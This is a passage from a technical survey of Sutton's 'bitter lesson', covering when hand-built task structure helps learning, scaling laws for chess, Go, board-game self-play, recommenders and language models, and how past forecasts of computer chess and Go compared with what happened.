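The theory covers systems that apply one learned rule repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if training shows every step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. If training shows only final answers, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but no faster. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) reports that some tasks do need that many examples, and that learning from final answers can be computationally hard even when learning each step is easy.

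*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a proof in which the learner sees only final answers. The learner tries every possible way of filling in the missing steps, then uses fresh examples to decide which of the resulting predictors to trust. The final answers contain enough information for this to work in principle, but with 20 examples of ten one-bit steps each, there are 2^200 ways to fill in the steps, which is too many for any computer to try.

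Steps supplied by people therefore mostly save computation, which Sutton expects to become cheap. This supports his argument only to a limited extent, because if the work doubles with every extra bit, doubling computer power lets the system handle only one more bit. Cheaper computation alone will never make a 200-bit version of such a task practical, although a better learning method might.

### Hints that later became unnecessary

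Most tasks are easier to learn than parity because a partial solution improves the score. For example, a chess program that only counts the value of the pieces will beat one that has no way to evaluate positions. Outside of proofs, it is hard to tell whether a task needs to be split or the model just needs better training.

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) tested whether networks could tell if three simple shapes in a small image were all the same, when each was rotated and sometimes enlarged. Most standard methods were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. They then trained the first part of a network with hints that labeled the shape, if any, in each patch of the image.

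| Training images | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

The network without hints had the same structure and also improved with more data, but far more slowly. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that training gets stuck when a task combines two difficult parts. They suggested that people learn such things from each other because they would get stuck in the same way if they tried to learn them alone.

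Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same task without hints. Their network had 98.5% fewer parameters and used newer general-purpose techniques, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range. Its error was 1% with the original 80,000 images and zero with 486,000. The apparent limit of end-to-end learning was therefore due to the training methods that Gülçehre and Bengio had tried.

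Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder. An image contained eight symbols of up to four kinds, and the network had to decide whether every symbol could pair off with another of its kind. ResNet-34, a standard vision network, averaged 79% after 100 million images. A much smaller network that added up evidence for each kind of symbol across the image got 100%. It was trained without hints, but its designers had arrived at it by thinking about how to solve the task, so they had put their knowledge into the network design instead of the labels.

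Other experiments from that period found that parts which are easy to learn separately can be hard to learn together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of the slopes in several images, each showing a sloping line. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task with one or two images but failed completely with three. It learned quickly when they also gave it a label for each line.

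Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, chained together small networks that only had to pass on their input unchanged. Each extra network made training take about ten times as long, and with five of them, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations. In another test, one part of a system learned how a robot's moves changed its position on a board, while another part planned five moves ahead. Training them together worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each part learned without trouble when trained separately.

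Glasmachers admits that these tasks are somewhat contrived. Two years later, MuZero successfully trained the same two kinds of parts together on far harder games. The failure of end-to-end training on a task today is weak evidence that it will still fail with the methods available in a few years, unless there is also a proof like the one for parity.

### Steps that make learning harder

Splitting can also make a learnable task impossible. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a parity task in which each layer can combine only two inputs at a time, but the answer depends on more than two. The first layer can't learn if it is trained alone, because no pair of bits is correlated with the answer and the gradient is therefore zero. Training all the layers together lets later layers combine the pairs into larger groups, which gives the first layer a useful signal. In small experiments,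 a network trained this way learned the task.

An intermediate step can also be harder to learn than the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where the first step looks up an entry in an unknown table, but the final answer is the same whatever the table contains. A learner can get the answer right without any examples, but to get the step right reliably, it needs at least half as many examples as the table has entries. Requiring the learner to get that step right makes the task harder for no benefit, and this may be difficult to notice in a real system.

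### Proving that failures are rare

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who both worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue for splitting the task into parts for safety reasons. If a car may fail only once in a billion decisions, testers of an end-to-end system need to observe something like a billion decisions. With far fewer, they would probably see no failures whether or not the system was safe enough.

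Now suppose that an accident requires several separate failures at once, such as a camera and a radar both missing a car. Then

chance of an accident ≤ c^T × (chance of failure 1) × … × (chance of failure T)

Here T is the number of failures, and c limits how much more likely each failure becomes once the others have happened. If the failures are independent, c is 1. With three failures that each have a one-in-a-million chance, and c = 1.1, the result is about 1.3 × 10^−18. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three failures would support that figure with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take around 10^18 examples.

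Multiplying probabilities lowers the chance that a chain of stages works, since every stage must work, but it also lowers the chance that a set of backups fails, since they must all fail.

The weak point of this argument is the value of c. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one car in a million, but heavy rain affects both, so the radar also fails in 1% of the cases where the camera does. Then c is 10,000, and both fail together once in 100 million cases instead of once in a trillion. To measure that 1%, testers would need to see hundreds of camera failures, which would take hundreds of millions of examples. That is still far fewer than a trillion, so splitting the task helps, but by much less than the formula gives with c = 1.1. The argument also concerns only what testers can prove, and an end-to-end system might drive just as well even if nobody could show it.

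### Replies to Sutton, and Sutton's later view

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month in an essay called "A Better Lesson". He argued that successful learning systems still depended on human ingenuity, now applied to designing networks and preparing data, and that a fair comparison should count a system's total cost. DeepMind's comparison of Go networks supports his point about network design, but it doesn't show that good design requires knowledge of Go.

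David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton extended the original argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expected progress from human data to slow down and wanted agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. On this view, the text used to train a language model is also built-in human knowledge, which helps at first and later holds the system back.

This explains why Sutton isn't more enthusiastic about language models, although many people cite his essay in support of them. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, though that seems hard to measure. He and Javed also call synthetic training data "a big mistake", because the world is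 vastly more complex than any simulator. That objection doesn't apply to chess, where the simulator is exact. It partly applies to coding, because a computer can run a program exactly but can't determine whether the program is what the user wanted.

### Slow feedback

Learning from experience is slow when each result takes a long time to arrive. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The FIL Hypothesis* that this limits purely data-driven methods. "FIL" stands for feedback information loop, the time between making a prediction and finding out whether it was right. A million checks add up to 12 days if each takes one second, but 114 years if each takes one hour.

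Those figures assume one check at a time. With a thousand running at once, 114 years becomes 42 days. Kuaishou's recommender also waits for its results, but they come from hundreds of millions of viewers. The number of results per week matters more than the delay, and Rozanov and colleagues' own formula reflects this:

attempts = checks at once × time available / time per check

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^attempts

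where p is the chance that a single attempt works. Suppose a team has one week and can run ten checks at once, each lasting an hour. That allows 1,680 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 works, the team has a 15% chance of success. If expert knowledge raises that to one in 1,000, the chance is 81%. But if a check takes only a minute, the team can make about 100,000 attempts and will almost certainly succeed without the expert.

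Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea by having language models write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, for 100 tasks. Checking a kernel takes between 2 and 30 minutes. In the baseline, a model wrote a kernel, received the results and tried again. The other version added expert advice for whichever stage had failed: compiling, running, giving correct results, or beating the standard PyTorch version on speed.

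| Model | Compiles, without and with advice | Correct, without and with advice | Faster than PyTorch, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28%, 57% | 9%, 20% | 5%, 9% |
| Devstral-2512 | 38%, 69% | 9%, 14% | 5%, 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53%, 63% | 21%, 33% | 4%, 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40%, 53% | 2%, 12% | 0%, 3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 60%, 63% | 22%, 23% | 5%, 1% |

The advice helped most models write kernels that compiled and worked. It helped much less with speed, which was the goal, and only one model showed a statistically significant improvement at beating PyTorch.

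The last two rows compare a general model with a related model that had more training on code. The extra training raised the share of correct kernels from 2% to 22%, and after that the advice added almost nothing. Rozanov and colleagues take this as a sign that expert knowledge matters when data is scarce. The result fits Sutton's third premise at least as well, since the built-in knowledge helped until more learning replaced it.

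The experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because it never varied the delay. A direct test would give models the same tasks with different limits on the number of checks, and measure whether the advice helps more when the limit is tighter. It probably would, for the reason in the formula, but nobody knows how large the effect is for models that have already learned a lot about the task from other data.

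### Specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI should specialise, though they explicitly accept Sutton's lesson. They distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it. As computation grows, people building a system to predict protein structures will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins than if it also has to fold laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program.

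Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their argument for specialisation on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. This is weak support, because nearly all of those problems are random noise that nobody wants to solve. Their better argument is that a system with limited capacity has to divide it among its tasks, which can interfere with each other. They acknowledge that tasks can also help each other when they have something in common, so how far to specialise depends on the tasks. Choosing a narrow task is a human decision that more computation doesn't make obsolete, and a system can still learn everything within that task end to end.

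### The conditions that decide

Whether splitting a task by hand helps depends mostly on how much data there is, how quickly results arrive, how much computation is available, and how well people know the true parts of the task.

| | Judging chess positions | Choosing videos | Writing GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Unlimited, from self-play | Plentiful, but only for videos that viewers saw | One result per attempt |
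| Feedback | Almost instant | Slower, but from millions of viewers at once | 2 to 30 minutes |
| Computation | Plentiful in training, scarce during a game | Scarce for each request | Every check occupies a graphics processor |
| Known parts | Exact rules, but no exact formula for a position's value | No agreed list of what people enjoy | A kernel must compile and run before it can be correct or fast |

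In chess, all the conditions favour learning the evaluation, and because the rules are exact, they favour keeping a search that applies them. In video recommendation, engineers separated retrieval from ranking to save computation, not because human taste divides that way, so having more computation available is a good reason to merge them. The stages of kernel writing belong to the task itself, because a kernel must compile before it can be fast, however much data a model has seen.

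A part of a task breakdown is safer to build in if it is true. The symmetries of a physical equation will still hold when computers are a thousand times faster, while a rule of thumb about rooks may turn out to limit how well a chess program plays. But even a true part may not be useful to spell out, since a model trained on enough code may have already learned it.

The conditions also change at different speeds. Computation gets cheaper for everyone, but faster chips won't shorten a chemical synthesis that takes a week. To get results faster, chemists would need more laboratories working in parallel or a simulator accurate enough to learn from.

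## Measurements of how capability grows with computation and data

Researchers can use scaling laws to test Sutton's claim that search and learning keep improving as computation grows. These laws often fit the data very well, but a good fit reliably predicts the performance of larger systems only under certain conditions.

### Fitting a power law

Most scaling laws are power laws. Suppose a model's loss falls as computation to the power −0.05:

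loss = a × computation^(−0.05)

If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of about this size for language models in 2020.

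To find the exponent, researchers take logarithms of both sides, which turns the curve into a straight line:

log loss = log a − 0.05 × log computation

Suppose three training runs, each using ten times as much computation as the last, reach losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18. A linear regression of log loss on log computation gives a slope of −0.05 and predicts a loss of 2.83 for a fourth run with ten times the computation of the third.

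Many fits also include a floor, a loss that no amount of computation can remove. A viewer's next choice is partly random, for example, so no model can predict it perfectly. Small runs reveal little about where the floor is. Here is the same power law next to a steeper one with an invented floor of 1.5:

| Computation | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
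| 100 | 3.18 | 3.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

At 100 units the two curves differ by 0.03, which could easily be noise between training runs. At a million units they differ by 0.29. After that, the first curve keeps falling toward zero while the second levels off.

### Average loss and success at a task

A model's loss is usually an average over many examples, so it can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose one chess network gives the right move a probability of 50% in each of two positions, while another gives it 90% in the first and 28% in the second. Both networks have an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, but the second will usually solve the first position and fail the second.

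Loss can also be a poor guide to overall performance. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained game-playing networks of many sizes and found that playing strength grew with size according to a simple law. However, the networks' loss on positions labelled by a program that solves the game predicted this growth poorly.

The language model with the highest overall score does not necessarily lead on every skill. According to *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the group's general index of capabilities in September 2026 but did not lead on software engineering.

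### Sixty years of chess and Go ratings

The longest record of how capability grows with computation comes from chess, where for most of that time people wrote the programs' evaluation functions by hand. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected ratings and hardware details for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. On average, ratings rose by 37.6 Elo points a year and computing power by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Deep Blue's builders had used a similar rule, 200 points for every tenfold gain in speed, to plan how much hardware they needed to beat Kasparov.

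In Go, program ratings rose by 84 points a year from the 1970s, and each tenfold increase in computing power since 1990 was associated with a 246-point rise.

Whether this counts as fast or slow growth depends on the scale. A Princeton CITP blog post, from the university's technology policy centre, used the straight line in chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing and algorithms can produce much slower growth in performance. Some readers replied that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential. Neumann and Gros give the conversion. Each player has a strength γ, and

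expected score = own γ / (own γ + opponent's γ)

Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ

Adding 400 points therefore multiplies γ by ten. If ten times the computation adds 242 points, γ grows as computation to the power of 242/400, or about 0.6. Each side was right about the scale it used, but neither scale measures how much a stronger chess program is worth.

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. They attributed only the remaining 12% in chess to other causes, such as better algorithms. The 88% probably overstates the contribution of hardware. Software also improved nearly every year, and because the regression included only computing power, the 88% includes any software gains that rose alongside it.

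*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a 2013 study by Katja Grace, reports that chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her estimates were noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of the improvement.

Running new software on old machines helps separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from faster hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that a recent version of Stockfish could have reached Deep Blue's level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. Better algorithms had reduced the computation needed by a factor of about a hundred. Chess programs with neural networks lost more strength on slow hardware, which suggests that the learned parts depended more on modern computers than the hand-written parts did.

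Even this test doesn't fully separate the effects of software and hardware, because people design programs for the computers they have. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes measuring this adaptation by playing old and new programs against each other at several levels of computation.

Over decades, hand-written chess programs produced one of the steadiest trends in computing. This weakens an argument sometimes made for learned systems, that smooth, predictable growth is a special property of learning. Some of the regularity in chess probably came from the hardware, and some from averaging over many small improvements by many programmers.

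### Did AlphaGo and AlphaZero break the trend?

The research project AI Impacts measures a sudden advance by how many years early it came. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the calculation is

years early = size of the jump / previous yearly rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts counts a jump in a technological trend as a substantial discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. It examined 38 trends and found at least one such jump in 20 of them, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

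*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, reports no large jumps in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. That year the association began testing programs on faster computers, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

These ratings don't include AlphaZero, which never played on the association's hardware. Its lead over Stockfish in their two matches, about 100 and then 52 Elo points, equals only one to three years of progress at the rate that Thompson and colleagues found, so it did little to change the trend for the best chess program. AlphaZero did break the trend among programs that learned their evaluation, where the jump was far larger, since only two years earlier Giraffe had been well below the best hand-written programs.

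Go is a better candidate. AI Impacts has no completed study of it, but a rough version of the calculation is possible. DeepMind's ratings rose by about 2,000 points between the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. At the old rate of 84 points a year,

2,000 / 84 − 2 ≈ 22 years early

That would be a substantial discontinuity, but the two rating scales may not match. DeepMind rated its programs by playing them against each other, while Thompson and colleagues derived their ratings from games against people, many played with handicaps. Handicap games can be hard to interpret. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes three games in 1997 in which the leading program, Handtalk, played trainee professionals with a very large head start of 11 stones and won two.

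Faster hardware during play can't explain the jump. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a gain of 2,000 points would take more than 100 million times as much. AlphaGo Zero also played on fewer chips than the 2015 version. Thompson and colleagues measured the speed of the hardware that programs used, which doesn't include the computation DeepMind spent on training.

Money also explains part of AlphaGo's jump in performance. A few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, and nobody before Google had spent as much on Go. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AlphaGo broke the trend in performance even though it added very little new technology. If he is right, steady progress in methods doesn't guarantee steady progress in what systems can do.

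Over a longer period, the change looks less abrupt. According to AI Impacts, Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and chess programs took about 49 years (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020).

### Self-play on small boards

In the historical series, hardware, software and budgets changed together. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) kept the method fixed and varied only the size of the network, the length of training and the size of the problem. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and used about 700 million games to rate those versions.

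On every board, the best result for a given amount of training stayed near random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of computation, and levelled off at perfect play. During the linear rise, ten times the computation added about 500 points. Increasing the board's width by one multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 7^4, or 2,400, times as much as a 5×5 board. Curves fitted to the smaller boards accurately predicted results on the larger ones.

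Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when a network discovered some key idea about the game, but found no such spikes.

| Systems | Computation counted | Elo points per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | During play | 242 | 60% |
| Go programs since 1990 | During play | 246 | 60% |
| Self-play on Hex | In training | 500 | 70% |
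| Self-play on Connect Four and Pentago | In training | 220 | 59% |

The last row comes from Neumann and Gros, who also used AlphaZero's method. Its similarity to the first two rows may be a coincidence, since the historical series include decades of software improvements.

Jones also measured the trade-off between computation during training and computation during play. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the computation during play to reach the same strength. This held until the program's search shrank to a single position. If a program costs $100 to train and 15 cents a game to run, a version with ten times the training would cost $1,000 to train and 1 cent a game to run. The extra $900 pays for itself after about 6,400 games, so the right balance depends on how much people will use the program.

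Performance also improved predictably with more thinking time. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) accurately extrapolated how one of Jones's programs improved with a larger search, using a formula that smoothly joins several power laws so that the curve can bend.

Neumann and Gros asked how large a network should be for a given amount of training computation. In the two games they studied, playing strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 when training was long enough. When the network was the best size for the computation available, strength grew as computation to the power 0.55. The best size therefore grows as computation to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63. With ten times the computation, the network should be about four times as large.

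AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small by that rule, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly in training but improved little toward the end, which fits the idea that DeepMind would have done better to train a larger network for less time. But nobody has shown that a rule from Connect Four holds for Go. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four program the same computation per move, the largest networks searched so few positions that they lost their advantage.

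### Larger networks that played worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, applied the same method to checkers and to Oware, a game in which players capture seeds. In both games, playing strength rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings scored higher, which shows that the original ones had not reached perfect play.

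Their explanation starts from a theory that other researchers had proposed for why language models follow scaling laws. Suppose a task consists of many small skills, and the nth most common one comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/n^1.05. Suppose also that larger networks learn more of these skills, starting with the most common. After a network has learned the first n skills, the total frequency of the rest falls as n^(−0.05). The average loss can then follow a power law even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

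Positions in board games have a similar distribution, with a few very common ones and a huge number of rare ones. In Connect Four, the common positions are mostly openings, and larger networks evaluated positions of every frequency better. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until the board is almost empty, so many games end in the same few positions. The larger Oware networks got better at these endings, which a search can solve easily, and worse at openings, which matter far more. The largest network first improved at openings and then lost some of that improvement.

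Neumann and Gros suspect that the endings stayed in memory because their correct values hardly changed during training, while the values of openings kept shifting as the program improved. They have not confirmed this, and the problem remained when they removed late positions from the training data. All their networks were small and of a simple type, so a better training method might avoid the decline. But a law fitted only to the smaller Oware networks would have predicted steady gains instead of the reversal.

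### Language models and sudden gains

Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws relating a language model's loss to its size, training data and computation. The laws fitted their measurements well, but the exponents were inaccurate, partly because the experiments had not adjusted the step size in training to the length of each run. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the exponents, which meant training smaller models on more data for the same budget.

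Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used an S-shaped curve with a ceiling to predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner.

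Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right:

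| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If errors on different digits are independent, steady progress on each digit looks like a sudden jump in fully correct answers. A measure that gives partial credit would show the improvement earlier.

That explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs a correct total has little use for eight right digits out of ten, and a program that passes nine of its ten tests may still be unusable. Not all sudden gains come from scoring. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, which also covers the parity problem, reports networks whose loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped abruptly, although their weights had been changing gradually throughout.

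Capability can also be measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time they take a person. The evaluation group METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR put this length at about 50 minutes for the best model and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings at that rate would bring it to nearly seven hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least roughly kept pace with that trend. In METR's study, the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they could complete half the time.

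All these trends reflect both larger training runs and better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. An ordinary scaling law holds the method fixed, so software progress shifts the whole curve.

Prices reflect both kinds of progress, along with cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or about 47-fold in 18 months. Individual benchmarks can differ widely from this average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

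### Recommenders with different ceilings

For recommenders, size helped less at first. *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (Ardalani, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fitted power laws with a floor to the loss of models that predicted clicks at Meta. Training on ten times as much data removed roughly a fifth of the loss above the floor. Adding parameters had almost stopped helping, because industry-scale models were already on the flat part of the curve. Yet between 2019 and 2021, the number of parameters in Facebook's recommendation models had grown 20-fold, while their training data had grown only 2.4-fold.

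Ardalani and colleagues limited this conclusion to the model design they tested, and newer designs do benefit from size. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling New Frontiers* that this benefit depends on the data. They added layers to several recommenders, including Meta's HSTU and one that used the design of Meta's language model Llama. The table shows how often the user's next item was among the first ten recommendations.

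| Blocks of layers | HSTU, films | HSTU, books | Llama design, films | Llama design, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2% | 5.6% | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 6.5% | 34.5% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 35.2% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% |
| 32 | 35.7% | 5.8% | 35.5% | 2.1% |

Both designs kept improving on the film data as blocks were added. On the book data, HSTU got worse after 16 blocks, and the Llama design lost more than half its accuracy. Such a steep drop looks like a training failure, though the scores alone can't establish the cause.

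Even within one company's data, the laws differ by task. In May 2026, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, reported tests of Netflix models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the layers that encode and score titles. They held the data fixed and used a score that averages 1 divided by the position of the right title, so a title in fourth place earns 0.25. This avoids the sudden jumps that a simple pass mark can produce. For each task they fitted

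score = ceiling − (parameters / N₀)^(−a)

where N₀ and a are constants for that task.

| Task | Fitted ceiling | What it suggests about larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 | Still a worthwhile relative gain |
| What a viewer wants now | 0.604 | Little more to gain |
| Choices driven by timing or availability | 1.075 | Close to perfect prediction |

The last ceiling is impossible, since the score can't exceed 1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, but it is also a reason to be cautious about ceilings estimated from fitted curves. The other ceilings apply only to the data and training objective the researchers used. For the second task, predictions that were 48 hours old scored 41% lower, so updating predictions more often may be more useful than building a larger model.

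### Predicting a full-scale run

Companies mostly want to know whether a particular change will help their largest model. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, a November paper from Meta and the National University of Singapore, tested this with more than 40 changes to model design, training and data. For nearly all of them, a power law fitted the results:

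log loss = constant + b × log parameters + c × log data

The constants differed from one change to the next, so each needed its own small runs. Chen and colleagues used runs at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale. Because both the model and the data shrink, a half-scale run costs a quarter as much as a full one, and the five together cost

0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.55

of a full run. The regression also gives a margin of error for its prediction. The researchers accepted a change only if it had more than a 90% chance of cutting full-scale loss by at least 1%. In their tests, this rule correctly separated helpful changes from unhelpful ones.

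When Chen and colleagues added film genres to the input of a recommender built on a Llama language model, it did worse with a tenth of the data but better with all of it, so a single small run could have been misleading. The same change made a model from the Qwen family worse at full scale. The fitted curves predicted both results. But with genres added, the performance of a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters no longer followed a power law. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to handle the longer input.

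These predictions extend a curve from half scale to full scale, about four times the computation, and were checked against the full-scale runs. This is strong support for using scaling laws to plan the next training run, but much weaker support for predicting what a model with a million times the computation would do, because over that range even a small error in the floor matters and the training method will almost certainly change.

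A scaling law also cannot predict the effects of methods that were not in its data. A curve fitted to Go programs in 2014 could have predicted quite well how much faster computers would improve those programs, but not how strong AlphaGo Zero would be, because most of its strength came from a kind of training that none of them used.

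## Forecasts compared with what happened

People made predictions about computer Go for decades before AlphaGo, and about computer chess for even longer. In the best-known prediction, Simon and Newell (1958) wrote in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Some forecasters also gave reasons for their dates, and these reasons show whether they thought a program would first need the knowledge of human experts.

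### Chess and Go

| Forecast | Did it assume expert knowledge? | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion within ten years | Yes, human rules of thumb | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| David Levy, 1968: no program beats him in a match within ten years | Not stated | He won the bet | None |
| Levy, 1980s: a program beats the world champion in 1997 | No, fast search | 1997 | None |
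| Piet Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years | Not stated | 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007: champion-level Go within ten years | No, fast search | 2016 | Right date, wrong method |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go in four years | No, a trend in ratings | 2016 | One year too early |
| Levy, until 2016: champion-level Go in about 2035 | Yes | 2016 | About 19 years too late |

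Simon and Newell thought researchers had begun to understand the rules of thumb people use when no reliable method exists, and could program computers to use and learn them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their evidence. One program could find proofs of theorems, another could learn to tell an O from an A, and others could design small electric motors or play a fair game of checkers. Simon warned his audience that very few such programs existed yet. According to *ComputerChess History*, the forecast failed because people had grossly underestimated how hard it would be to model human thought.

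Levy was the Scottish chess champion when he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that he wouldn't lose to a computer. He later wrote an article that correctly predicted the year when "brute force" programs, which rely on fast search, would beat Kasparov.

Go looked much harder than chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reported that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, and that even then there would be no simple way to tell who was winning. The Go programmer David Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. His program recognised about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and used them to narrow about 200 legal moves down to 5 or 10. Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan, said a reasonably intelligent beginner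 could beat every existing program within a few months.

Levy's Go forecast was too late because he assumed that programs would need human knowledge and thought it would be hard to capture. He explains in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that strong players often say one side has "better shape" but can't explain what they mean, so he didn't see how programmers could get the knowledge out of them. He was right about the players, but AlphaGo learned from their moves without any explanation, and AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Simon also assumed that programs would need human knowledge, but his forecast was too early because he thought it would be easy to capture.

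Hsu, who had started the Deep Blue project, thought the Go programmers were wrong about search. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he proposed combining alpha-beta pruning with a trick that imagines a player giving up a turn. If that player is still far ahead after a shallow search, the program drops the line. Hsu estimated that the two methods together would reduce the effective number of choices per move to about its fourth root. With 200 choices per move, looking 12 moves ahead would then produce

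200^(12/4) = 8 million

final positions. Working out which stones were safe in each one might take up to a million more positions, or 8 trillion in all. Hsu expected that within ten years a machine could search more than 100 trillion positions per second.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, just within the ten years Hsu had forecast, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017, as AI Impacts notes. But most of the strength that Hsu had expected to come from speed came from a learned evaluation instead.

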